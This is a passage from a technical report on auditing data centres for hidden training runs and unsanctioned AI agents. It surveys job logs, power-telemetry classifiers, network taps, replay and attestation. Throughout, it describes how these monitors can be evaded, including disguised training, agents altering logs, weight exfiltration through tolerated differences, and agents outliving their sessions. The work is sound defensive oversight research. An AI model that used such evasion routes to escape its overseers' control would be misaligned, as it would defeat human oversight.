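- Developers want to finish training within about 18 months.

Software would first compare each workload with thresholds for total operations, operations per second and the speed of connections between servers. It would treat a workload above all three thresholds as training, and one above only one or two as possible training. Seferis and Fist suggest a total-operations threshold of 10²⁴, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ limit in the 2023 order, so that the software also detects parts of a larger run.

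The software would then add up the customer's possible training workloads, combining those that ran one after another and those that ran at the same time while exchanging large amounts of data. If the combined total or speed exceeded the limit for a single large run, the software would mark the customer for inspection.

Seferis and Fist tested the method by reasoning through scenarios, not by running it on real workloads. They conclude that it would work unless the parts of a training run could proceed with almost no communication between them, which researchers have not shown to be possible for the most advanced models. They accept extra false alarms to avoid missing a run, but have not measured how many false alarms there would be or how many runs the method would catch. "Likely feasible" is a fair description of their design.

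The method also depends on someone else's identity checks to establish correctly which accounts belong to the same customer, because the software groups workloads by customer. Cloud companies could help by comparing customer lists. Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, which can find the names that appear on both lists without revealing the others, but they warn that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors.

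The method is of little use for a stray agent, because a single server in the example facility would need about four years at full speed to reach even the lower threshold of 10²⁴ operations.

### Jobs inside an AI developer

An AI developer's internal jobs may have no outside customer, so the audit needs a substitute. The simplest is a named owner for every job.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends linking each agent to a named person who oversees its configuration and behaviour. The company would give the agent its own permissions in the usual access system instead of letting it use an employee's login. If the scheduler also rejected jobs without an owner, an auditor could compare the job log with the current staff list to find jobs whose owners had left the company.

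Requiring a person to approve everything would soon become impractical. If each of the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform needed one approval a day, and each approval took a minute, the reviews would take 500 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 60 people. Those reviewers would probably stop reading the requests carefully. *Risks and Controls* suggests letting software approve low-risk actions that someone can reverse, and limiting how many requests each reviewer handles. It also recommends adding known bad requests to the queue to see how many the reviewers catch. An auditor should ask for those results, because a record of human approval means little if the reviewers miss most of the bad requests.

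An agent without permission to start a large job might also get one started by asking another agent that has permission. Security specialists call this the *confused deputy* problem. The log would show a job from an agent with valid permission, even though nobody had authorised the request. To prevent this, the company can check at every important step that the original person's permission covers the action, and give each new agent narrower permissions than the agent that started it.

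An agent's permissions should expire when nobody is supervising it. When an agent that has started others shuts down, the others may carry on unsupervised. *Risks and Controls* recommends passing the shutdown signal to them, limiting how long each agent can run and capping the number that can run at once. The Singapore Consensus adds that organisations need a clear policy for agents that keep running after the session in which a user authorised them. Their credentials might expire, pass to someone else or require a new authorisation.

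With a seven-day limit, an abandoned agent on one server could use at most 1,344 accelerator-hours before it needed a person to renew its permission. The scheduler would have to enforce the limit, since an agent that ignored its instructions might also ignore its expiry date. A shorter limit would reduce the waste but interrupt legitimate work more often, and frequent renewals would again lead people to approve requests without reading them.

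### What the named person knows

Even if every link in the chain is valid, the person at the end may not know what is running. An employee might sign a delegation for an agent to run "overnight experiments", and the agent might use it to start forty other agents, all within its permissions. Each would have its own identifier and a valid link to the employee, who might never have looked at any of them. Those jobs would fail the test of having a responsible party who knows about them.

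Better credentials would not solve this, because they record that someone gave permission but not what that person understood then or remembers now. The auditor still has to ask the employee what the job is for and how to stop it, preferably before showing them the record, so that they can't read the answer from it.

An employee who cannot answer questions about a workload is not in control of it. Even an employee who answers them honestly might be mistaken, describing the experiments they asked for when the agents were doing something else.

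## Classifying workloads from power and hardware readings

Hardware readings let an auditor check what a job is doing without seeing the customer's code or data. If an employee says a job answers customers' questions, but its power draw follows the pattern of a training run, the employee is either mistaken or lying.

A *classifier* is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort things into categories. Researchers have built several that estimate a workload's type from power draw and similar readings, mostly to find hidden training runs that an AI treaty might forbid. They work well in the laboratory, but they are much less useful for finding inference, which is what an unsanctioned agent mainly needs.

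### Why training looks different from inference

In a *forward pass*, a model runs its input through layers of calculations to produce a prediction. Training adds two steps. In the *backward pass*, the chip works back through the layers to find how much each parameter contributed to the prediction's error. In the *optimiser update*, it then changes the parameters slightly to reduce that error.

The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training a model on a sentence takes about three times as much as running the model on it. By a common rule of thumb, a forward pass takes two operations per parameter for each *token*, which is a word or part of a word. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token for inference and 48 billion for training.

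*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that this extra energy fundamentally constrains anyone hiding a training run, because they can spread the energy use out or train less but cannot avoid it. That is true for each token, but an auditor who doesn't know how many tokens a chip processed can't apply the three-to-one ratio. A chip doing inference at full speed might draw as much power as one in training because it processes more tokens in the same time.

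A single snapshot is an unreliable way to tell training from other workloads. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training setups on an Nvidia H100 and compared how much arithmetic the chip did for each byte it moved to or from memory. In 101 of them, the ratio was in the same range as for training. Reading a long prompt was particularly similar to training. Writing an answer was less similar, because the chip then spends most of its time fetching data from memory.

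The pattern over time is more distinctive. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 and found that the optimiser update, a training step that inference lacks, stood out most. It causes a short, deep dip in power, probably because the chip is waiting for its memory.

The power draw of a large training run also rises and falls about once a second, because thousands of chips go through the steps together. They draw a lot of power while calculating and less while exchanging results. This cycle is much weaker on one chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that it changed the power draw of a single A100 by only about 0.4 per cent.

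### How the classifier works

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses nine readings that Nvidia's GPUs already provide, taken once a second:

- how busy the processor and the memory are (two readings);
- how much memory is in use;
- power draw and temperature;
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory;
- the rate at which data enters and leaves the chip over its main connection to the rest of the computer.

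Collecting them does not noticeably slow the workload, and they contain no code, data or model parameters.

The software divides the readings into short windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculates 166 *features*, or numerical summaries, for each one. Of these, 117 are ordinary statistics, such as the average and the spread of each reading. Most of the others describe change over time. For example, the software compares the power readings with the same readings shifted by 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds. If power rises and falls every five seconds, the readings shifted by five seconds closely match the originals. Other features measure how quickly memory fills up and how often the chip switches between busy and idle.

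A *random forest* of 400 decision trees then classifies the window. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, and the software combines the results into a probability that the window contains training. An auditor can choose how high this probability must be for the software to flag the window.

The version that Rahman and Tajdari designed for practical use first separates AI from other work, then separates training from inference. The second step ignores absolute levels, such as average power, because they vary between chips and are easier to imitate.

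### How accurate it was

Rahman and Tajdari carried out 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine GPU models ranging from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 that they had disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 were neither, such as scientific simulation, video processing or an idle chip.

| Measure | What it means here | Result |
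|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all windows that the classifier labelled correctly | 98.2% |
| Recall | Share of training windows that it labelled as training | 98.9% |
| False-positive rate | Share of other windows that it wrongly labelled as training | 3.06% |
| Precision | Share of its "training" labels that were correct | 97.4% |

Precision would be lower in a facility where training is rare, because more than 60 per cent of these runs were training.

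The researchers tested the classifier only on runs it had not been trained on, but it could have been trained on other runs of the same program. In a harder test, with no disguised workloads, they held out every run of one workload, trained the classifier on the rest and tested it on the held-out workload. Accuracy averaged 97.6 per cent, so the classifier was not just memorising programs.

When the classifier was trained on data from eight GPU models, it was more than 99 per cent accurate on the ninth, whichever one the researchers left out. But when it was trained on data from a single consumer GPU, its accuracy on data-centre chips was often below 50 per cent. An operator would therefore need training data from several kinds of chip, preferably including some like its own.

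Disguised training was harder to detect. In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed new disguises and then retrained the classifier to recognise them. The original classifier missed some disguises almost every time, but after it was retrained on examples of a disguise, it caught every later use.

The classifier's accuracy on disguises absent from its training data matters more. To measure it, the researchers grouped the disguises into 20 families and tested the classifier on each family after training it on the others. Average accuracy was 95.2 per cent for the 18 families designed without using the classifier's internal workings. For the two designed using them, accuracy was 87 and 43 per cent.

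The 95.2 per cent average somewhat overstates how well the classifier would catch someone hiding a training run, because they would choose the disguise that worked best. The classifier caught one of the 18 families of disguise only 59 per cent of the time. Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to hide, and the classifier detected it at least 99.6 per cent of the time under every disguise.

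### Whether the readings are genuine

All of these results assume that nobody has tampered with the readings. That is reasonable if the suspect is a customer who controls only their own programs, since the operator collects the readings, but not if the suspect is the operator. Rahman and Tajdari say the chips would then need a protected way to report readings, a signature on each report and proof that nobody had replaced the monitoring software.

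An agent in a customer's account is in roughly the position of a dishonest customer. But an agent with administrator access could alter both the readings and the job log, so the auditor would need evidence from outside the machine.

Gargiulo and Kulp's method provides such evidence. They clamped a sensor around the H200's power cable and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. They then tested four disguises, each time training the classifier on three and testing it on the fourth. It detected three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, and the other 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule to detect the dip during the optimiser update raised the lowest figures to at least 98 per cent.

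The disguises also reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent in the models for which Gargiulo and Kulp give figures. However, their inference recordings covered only the processing of prompts, not the writing of answers, which is a large part of a chatbot's work. Their method also needs physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site. The example facility would need 10,000 of these sensors to cover every accelerator.

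A cheaper check uses an ordinary power meter. Rahman and Tajdari connected one to a desktop computer and found that some ways of disguising a workload made the rest of the machine work unusually hard. The computer then drew 180 to 230 watts more than the GPU's own reading, compared with 68 to 80 watts more during ordinary AI and scientific work.

Another approach tries to detect activity without trusted readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) examines how long computations and memory access take on a chip. These delays can reveal patterns of use even when an auditor trusts neither the chip nor the computer that contains it, which might help to show that a supposedly idle chip is busy.

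### From the laboratory to a data centre

Rahman and Tajdari tested only Nvidia chips and used no more than eight GPUs at a time, all in one computer. They did not test inference for many users at once, which is how a chatbot normally runs. Such a service mixes long and short requests, and its readings may look quite different from those of a single test program. Their false-positive rate is therefore weak evidence of how often the classifier would wrongly flag a busy chatbot.

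Earlier studies covered larger systems but easier problems. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 challenge based on MIT's Supercloud as evidence that readings can be used to distinguish AI from other computing when nobody is hiding anything. Kimpson cites studies since 2020 that identified programs on high-performance computers by their power use, also assuming an honest operator.

The evidence closest to a commercial fleet comes from POLCA, a 2023 study of power use in Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it found that training and inference had systematically different power patterns, and that inference used less power. This suggests that the difference persists at scale. But POLCA studied energy planning, so it gives no error rate for classifying customers' jobs.

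More detailed readings could help, but collecting them can greatly slow the workload. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used a *profiler*, a tool that programmers normally use to find out why software is slow. The profiler records 24 measurements for each small program that runs on the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari report that *Wave* identified families of inference workloads with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy but added 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time, so a one-minute job would take between 13 and 54 minutes.

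WAVE delays customers' jobs too much for any operator to run it continuously. But its task, distinguishing between kinds of inference, is closer to what this audit needs. An auditor might use WAVE for a short spot check if the customer agreed to the delay.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham instead studied how much could be learned from a single power meter for the whole facility. Such a meter's totals are a poor guide to how much computation took place, but the researchers looked for the repeating pattern that training produces in power use. In simulations where training was not disguised, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The meter had to take at least two readings a second.

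The most effective disguise tested hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute windows. Over a full day, the method still caught 87 per cent of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent per day. In a small experiment, a model trained with the disguise needed 93 per cent more computation to reach the same quality.

These results come from simulated power data because facility-scale measurements are proprietary. Kimpson and colleagues also had to build their own model of inference, which they have not checked against real measurements. They warn that some legitimate inference could have a similar rhythm, especially when a customer processes a large batch of documents at once.

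Koopmanschap and Barten are less optimistic about power data from outside a facility. They say a site about the size of the example facility has no power signature that distinguishes it from other large electricity users. The two views are compatible if Koopmanschap and Barten mean the size of the load, since a utility's ordinary records would not capture a one-second cycle.

The disagreement hardly matters when auditors are looking for a stray agent. The smallest main training run that Kimpson and colleagues simulated used a fifth of the power going to AI work. An agent on one of the example facility's servers would use a tiny fraction of that, and it may not be training anything.

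### What the readings can reveal about an unsanctioned agent

Agents and chatbots use the same calculations, so even a perfect version of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would label an agent's work only as inference.

Suppose the drug-research firm with the shared access key uses a language model to summarise papers, and a stray agent starts sending requests to the same model. The chips would do more of the same work, as they would if the firm's staff had a busy week. If the agent instead used a model hosted by an AI company, its own software could run on an ordinary processor, without the firm's accelerators.

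The readings are more useful when they conflict with something that the operator or customer has recorded.

| Conflict | Useful readings | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Activity on a server that the job log shows as idle | Power draw and memory in use | A repair test, or a job that did not shut down properly |
| Training in an account that declared only inference | Changes in power and memory over time | The customer has started adapting a model and has not updated its declaration |
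| Work that differs from the customer's declaration | Comparison with recordings of the declared work | New software or a change in demand |

Work on a server that should be idle is the easiest to find, and finding it doesn't require a classifier. An agent's model normally stays in GPU memory even during long waits for a tool to finish. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes. An operator could set an alert for any server that has no assigned job but is using several gigabytes of GPU memory.

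Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is best suited to detecting training under an inference contract. Operators could use it to follow Egan and Heim's suggestion that they reassess a customer whose inference begins to look like training. It could also reveal an agent adapting a model without permission, if the customer had declared no training. But many customers legitimately run both training and inference, and the classifier cannot identify which training runs they approved.

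Kimpson's method addresses the third conflict by checking whether work matches its declaration. The software learns only from recordings of the chip's electrical current during declared work, including idle periods, and raises an alarm when the current looks different. Kimpson tested it on one H200 with a small language model, hiding short bursts of training within declared inference. The software detected all 188 bursts, which lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

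The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. It raised none during that half-hour of inference, though the test was so short that the true rate during inference could be as high as six an hour.

An alarm from this method indicates undeclared work, whether or not that work is training, so the method suits this audit better than a training detector. For example, when Kimpson left prompt processing out of the recordings, the software flagged all of that processing. This suggests that it might notice some kinds of undeclared inference, but Kimpson did not test whether it could detect a second language model writing answers alongside the declared one.

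The method also needs complete recordings of the declared work. Software based on recordings from a single session flagged 29 per cent of the same text generation on other days. The operator of the example facility would need several days of recordings for each of 400 customers, and new ones whenever a customer changed its work. That may be practical for a company that runs one chatbot for months, but not for a research group that tries new software every day.

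Incomplete recordings can also disable the alarm without anyone noticing. The software learns what declared work looks like from one set of recordings and uses another to set a threshold for how unusual a reading must be to raise an alarm. In one of Kimpson's tests, idle periods were missing from the first set but present in the second. The software therefore rated idling as very unusual, set the threshold too high and missed all 188 bursts of training. It also raised no false alarms, so it would have appeared to be working.

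Kimpson recommends testing the alarm by running work that it should catch. The test work has to resemble what the auditor is looking for, because an alarm that catches obvious training may still miss work that looks more like the declared work. In an audit for stray agents, the auditor should therefore arrange for an undeclared agent to run on a few servers and see whether the alarm goes off.

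## Checking declared work against records that cannot be altered unnoticed

Most of the checks so far rely on records the operator keeps, such as the scheduler log or a customer's declaration. A dishonest operator could leave a job out, and an agent with administrator access could delete its own entries.

The auditor cannot stop people from changing files on their own machines, but can arrange things so that a change is obvious later.

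### Hashing and commitment

SHA-256 is a common way to compute a hash, or fingerprint, of data. It produces 32 bytes whether the input is one word or a year of logs. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover data from its SHA-256 hash, or to find two different files with the same hash.

Suppose the operator of the example facility hashes its job log every midnight and sends the hash to the auditor, who learns nothing about the jobs from it. Three months later the auditor asks for one day's log, hashes it and compares the result with the hash from that night. If anyone has deleted even one entry since then, the two hashes will differ. Cryptographers call this a *commitment*. The operator can keep the log private but can no longer change it without the auditor finding out.

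An auditor could work out very short or predictable data from its hash by hashing every possibility and looking for a match. To make this harder with a chatbot's answers, Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many messages together.

A commitment shows what the log contained at midnight, but not whether the log was accurate. If an agent deleted its entry at eleven o'clock, the deletion would go undetected. Hashing every minute would leave less time for such deletions, but an operator could still commit to a log that was false from the start. The auditor therefore also wants a record that neither the operator's staff nor any software on its machines can write to.

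### Recording what leaves the building

A *network tap* is a device that copies or fingerprints the data passing along a cable. Taps are ordinary equipment. MIRI mentions that Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, used 60 such devices in Frankfurt to capture and timestamp its network traffic. Cankaya and colleagues' design adapts them for a data centre whose operator and auditor distrust each other:

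1. The operator routes every cable that leaves the facility through a gateway containing taps. The gateway sits just inside the point where the facility removes the encryption that protects data on the internet.
2. The gateway overwrites spare fields in each message and sends messages on at fixed times, so that nobody can use these details to pass hidden information.
3. A processor in the gateway hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the auditor. Both sides note when each hash arrives.
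4. The operator stores the data behind the hashes, with an index showing which requests and answers each hash covers.
5. Later, the auditor picks some hashes and challenges the operator to produce the data. The data go to a separate checking facility, which hashes them again, re-runs the work and tells the auditor whether everything matched.

For example, one hash might cover 150 messages of one token each. The first 120 could be a complete answer to one user, and the other 30 the start of an answer to someone else. When the auditor challenges that hash, the operator looks up both requests and sends them to the checking facility with the answers. If the operator has lost or changed any of this data, the recomputed hash will not match the original.

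Cankaya and colleagues leave the design of the checking facility to others. MIRI's later draft would put it inside the operator's building, so that confidential data never leave. At least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the auditor and one by a third party, would run the same check separately and release a result only if their results matched.

### Why neither side has to trust the other's processor

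The auditor needs to know that the gateway hashes the real traffic, and the operator needs to know that the gateway sends the auditor only hashes. A processor that both sides trusted would meet both needs, but proving that a chip has no hidden flaw is extremely difficult. MIRI points out that arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with very simple chips.

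Cankaya and colleagues instead use optical splitters, pieces of glass that divide the light in a fibre so that two parties receive the same signal. A splitter contains no software, and either side can inspect it. The auditor supplies the hashing processor, and a splitter gives the operator a copy of everything it sends. The operator calculates the same hashes from its own data and can check whether the processor has added anything else.

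The auditor's processor could still hide a message in the timing of the hashes, so the hashes pass through a device belonging to the operator, which forwards them on its own schedule. A second splitter lets the auditor's processor confirm that this device has not changed the hashes.

The gateway also needs random numbers to overwrite the spare fields, and whoever chose them could use them to send a message. Each side therefore picks a number and commits to it before either reveals its choice. The gateway combines the two, so neither side can control the result.

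An ordinary audit may not need all of this, because an operator that wants to find an unsanctioned AI agent has no reason to attack the auditor's tap. The operator mainly needs to use a recorder that software on its machines cannot reach, and to send the hashes somewhere outside its control. MIRI recommends fixed-function taps that nobody can reprogram, which would also stop an agent with an administrator's password from reprogramming them.

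### What the taps would cost

Cankaya and colleagues estimate storage for a facility with 100,000 GPUs used only to answer users' requests. Each GPU produces 2,000 tokens a second, and each token leaves in its own message of about 200 bytes. The table below gives the figures for one year if the gateway hashes every message separately. The last column divides them by ten for the example facility.

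| | 100,000 GPUs | Example facility |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes, kept by the auditor | 200 petabytes | 20 petabytes |
| Data, kept by the operator | 1,260 petabytes | 126 petabytes |
| Disks for the operator's data | €22.5 million | €2.25 million |

A petabyte is a million gigabytes. The cost covers the disks, at €500 for 28 terabytes, but not the machines and electricity to run them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that it is less than 1 per cent of the cost of a data centre of that size. Their storage estimates are deliberately high for this kind of traffic. For instance, hashing 100 messages at a time would cut the auditor's share for the example facility to 0.2 petabytes.

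The estimates may not hold for a company that rents out machines, because its customers also upload datasets and download finished models. MIRI lists the real mix of traffic at AI data centres as an open question. Many customers encrypt their connections end to end. The gateway could hash the encrypted data, but only the customer would have the key needed to check what was inside.

Nobody has built the gateway, but Cankaya and colleagues have simulated it in software. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than the 100-gigabit links common at the edge of a data centre. Other researchers have built hardware that does parts of the job at full speed, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

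### What the taps would miss

The design works only if all data leaving the building goes through the gateway, so people would have to guard the site and check for other channels, such as radio signals or messages sent along the power supply. MIRI considers it much more realistic to keep hidden channels below about a kilobit a second than to eliminate them. That limit would prevent the theft of a one-terabyte model, which would take about 250 years to send out. But an agent could still send instructions at more than 50 tokens a second, which is faster than most people can read.

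The gateway targets the export of hidden results rather than the hidden work itself. This suits a treaty, because a state that trains a forbidden model usually wants to use it somewhere else. It also suits a search for agents that act on the outside world, since their messages have to cross the gateway. But an agent that stays inside, running experiments on the cluster or changing the operator's own files, might send out almost nothing.

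Taps inside the building would help with this. MIRI suggests drawing the boundary around groups of a few hundred accelerators. The example facility would have perhaps 30 such groups, and the taps would record the data passing between them. Taps on the links between individual accelerators would show even more, but those links carry far more data and are much harder to record.

MIRI also describes *memory challenges*, which test whether a machine has room for an undeclared program. The auditor fills the machine's memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. If another program has taken some of the space, the machine has to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere, so it answers late. Filling the memory of a whole group would interrupt work for tens of minutes. Early experiments are under way, but MIRI knows of no demonstration that timing over a network can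 distinguish one server's memory from another's.

### Re-running the work

Taps show that an answer left the data centre, but the operator might give a false account of how its machines produced it. *Re-execution* checks that account by running the declared model on the recorded request to see whether it gives the recorded answer.

Re-running declared work is a good way to check requests to language models, including those from agents. Each request contains the whole context, so the auditor can re-run one request without repeating the agent's earlier actions or visiting the same websites. The auditor needs the model's parameters to do this. Many jobs in a rented facility would be harder to re-run, because they use a customer's private code or data that have since changed.

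Even with the right model, the answer may differ. One reason is that chatbots are usually designed to choose each token partly at random. The auditor can remove this source of difference by using the same *seed*, the number from which the software generates its random choices.

The other reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips also round as they add up long lists of numbers, and the order of addition depends on the chip, the software and the *batch*, the group of requests that the chip processes together.

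These differences are tiny. In tests on software that converts text into numbers, *Signed but Steerable* (2026) found that changing the batch size altered the results by about one part in ten million at ordinary precision, and one in ten thousand at the lower precision common in AI. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave identical results. But when a model finds two tokens almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one it picks, and that changes the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with its random choices switched off and gave 80 different answers.

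### Allowing for small differences

Karvonen and colleagues feed the recorded request and answer into the model together, rather than having it generate the answer again, and work out which token it would have chosen at each position with the same seed. More than 98 per cent of tokens match exactly. Where one doesn't, they measure how far the recorded token's score fell below that of the token the model would have chosen. Rounding usually causes only small gaps, so a large average gap suggests that the operator used a different model or different settings.

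The method was tested on three models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters. After 300 tokens, it could tell a model from a copy compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Its score was above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, measured at false-alarm rates of up to 1 per cent. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The standard version could not reliably detect a small increase in the largest model's randomness setting when the recorded answers came from several types of GPU.

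A dishonest operator could still hide a little information in the differences that such a method tolerates. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) measured how much in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. For one model, replay cut the amount that could be hidden to less than 0.5 per cent of what unchecked answers could carry, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent. In their example, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

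Cankaya and colleagues apply the same result to a cluster of 200,000 GPUs working at full capacity and estimate less than three days. The two estimates differ because a bigger cluster sends out far more text. Under the second set of assumptions, the estimate for the example facility would be about a month and a half. Statistical replay is therefore good at detecting the wrong model but protects less well against theft from a very large site.

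### Getting exactly the same answer

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that auditors need not tolerate differences at all. In his tests, running a model twice under the same conditions nearly always gave identical results, down to the last bit. The exceptions came from a few programs that add numbers in whatever order they happen to arrive. To reproduce an answer, the auditor needs to know:

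- the model of chip;
- the exact parameters of the AI model;
- how the operator divided the AI model among the chips;
- the version of every relevant piece of software;
- the batch size at each step.

Only the batch size normally changes while the service is running, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so the auditor would not need the same hardware. In one test on part of a 4-billion-parameter model, it reproduced all 71 million values he compared. The approach is slow but may be practical for a sample. He estimates that re-running 3,200 typical requests a day to a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take about three server processors for the arithmetic alone, and at least ten times as many with the imitation included.

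The results cover inference on Nvidia chips. Training more often uses the kind of addition whose order varies, though some developers already avoid it.

Exact replay could also reveal undeclared work. If an agent's undeclared requests ran in the same batch as a customer's, the batch was larger than declared, and the customer's answers may reflect the larger batch's rounding. A replay at the declared batch size would then not reproduce those answers exactly. This check is unreliable because some batch sizes produce the same rounding, and the differences can disappear for long prompts.

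Some companies have instead changed their software so that batch size no longer affects the answer. Cankaya cites one version that reduced output by about 20 per cent, and a claim by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that its own version reduces it very little. This change makes replay easier but removes the clue about extra requests.

Another approach is to compute with whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results on ordinary processors and GPUs for the multiplications that make up most of a model's work. Its speed tests compare the method only with a slow version of itself, so they do not show how much speed a commercial service would lose by switching.

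### Proofs without re-running

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets an operator prove mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private data that went into it. The auditor would not need to see the model or re-run anything, but producing the proof takes far more computing than the original work.

Published estimates of how long proofs take differ widely. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues cite a calculation that proving a 2,000-token answer would therefore take about 18 days, plus 23 days of preparation. That calculation assumes that each token is proved separately. MIRI estimates that one GPU could prove about 108 requests a day, but its estimate assumes that the finished answer goes through the model in a single pass, and it leaves out the preparation. If MIRI is right,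 proofs are already fast enough for small samples. However, the proofs work with whole numbers, so they do not directly reproduce the rounding of the original chips.

### Attestation and confidential computing

In *attestation*, the machine that does the work supplies the evidence. A processor with this feature contains a secret signing key that can be traced to its manufacturer. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. On request, it signs a report containing those hashes, its security settings and a random number the auditor has just supplied. The random number shows that the report is new. The auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with those of approved software.

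*Confidential computing* combines attestation with protected memory, so that even the operator cannot read what a customer is running. Intel and AMD already offer it in server processors, Nvidia has offered it in data-centre GPUs since the H100, and Microsoft and Google rent out machines that use both kinds of chip. A customer could use it to show an auditor that an approved program had started, without handing over any data.

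The attestation report usually covers the firmware, the security settings and the software present at the start. If an approved program later downloads a model or launches an agent, the report remains valid unless the program is designed to measure what it loads. A stray agent could therefore run inside an attested machine, and the machine's protection would hide it from the operator.

The auditor also has to trust the manufacturer's design, supply chain and handling of keys. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that lets someone with physical access to a server obtain keys and forge the server's reports, with equipment costing less than $1,000. Operators always have physical access to their own servers, so attestation alone is weak evidence when the operator may be dishonest. It is better evidence when the concern is an agent, which cannot open a server and attach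 equipment. For agreements between rival states, MIRI would not rely on any single such chain of trust.

Baker and colleagues likewise combine methods that fail in different ways. Of their six layers, one uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices such as network taps and power sensors, and three depend on people and include whistleblower programmes. An operator who defeats the chips' security might still be caught by a tap or an employee.

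### How many records to check

Re-running every record would take something like a second data centre, so the auditor re-runs a random sample. The chance of picking at least one record from a hidden workload is:

chance = 1 − (1 − share of records re-run)^(number of records affected)

If the auditor re-runs 0.1 per cent of records, the results are:

| Records affected by the hidden workload | Chance of picking at least one |
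|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

An agent that sent a request every ten seconds would create 8,640 records a day, so the auditor would almost certainly pick one of them.

Cankaya and MIRI use the same formula, but they fix the number of checks and calculate what share of false records the auditor would notice. With 3,000 checks, the auditor has a 95 per cent chance of finding a problem that affects 0.1 per cent of records, however many records there are. Checking even a huge facility therefore seems to take little effort. This approach is reasonable for a treaty, where a cheat has to falsify a substantial share of the work to gain much.

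The number of records a stray agent produces does not grow with the size of the facility. If the example facility produced 100 million records a month and an agent accounted for 1,000 of them, 3,000 checks would have only a 3 per cent chance of including one of the agent's records. For a 63 per cent chance, the auditor would have to re-run 100,000 records a month, or about 3,300 a day. That is close to the daily number in Cankaya's estimate, so the re-runs might take a few dozen processors if every record were a typical request.

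The calculation assumes that the auditor chooses records at random after the operator has committed to them, and that the hidden work left records. An agent that ran on a server outside the logging system and sent nothing through a tap would have left none.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the auditor recognises a mismatch. If only half of the affected records look wrong when re-run, the chance of detection with 1,000 records falls from 63 to 39 per cent. Some mismatches will have innocent causes, so the operator and auditor need to agree in advance how to investigate them.

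### Comparing the methods

| Method | Maturity | What the auditor must trust | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular hashes of the job log | Routine technology | Whoever wrote the log, until they sent the hash | Nobody has changed the log since |
| Network taps with hashes | Ordinary taps are on sale; researchers have only simulated the version for parties who distrust each other | That no other route leaves the building | The operator has produced the data that really crossed the cable |
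| Replay that allows small differences | Tested on models of up to 30 billion parameters; software is available | The auditor's copy of the model and the seed | The answers fit the declared model and settings |
| Exact replay | Research prototype for Nvidia chips | That the records contain every detail needed | The declared calculation gives exactly the recorded answer |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Works on real models, but slowly | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | The declared calculation gives the stated result, without revealing the model's parameters |
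| Attestation | On sale and in use | The chip's manufacturer, and physical security | Approved software was present when the machine started |

An operator could start now by sending hashes of its job log to an outside party every few minutes and using attestation on machines that support it. An AI company could also replay samples of its own requests, since it already has the models. The full gateway makes more sense where the operator itself is under suspicion.

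### A true record of work that nobody requested

All of these methods compare what a machine did with what someone declared. A stray agent in an authorised account may pass these checks, because its work can match the declaration exactly.

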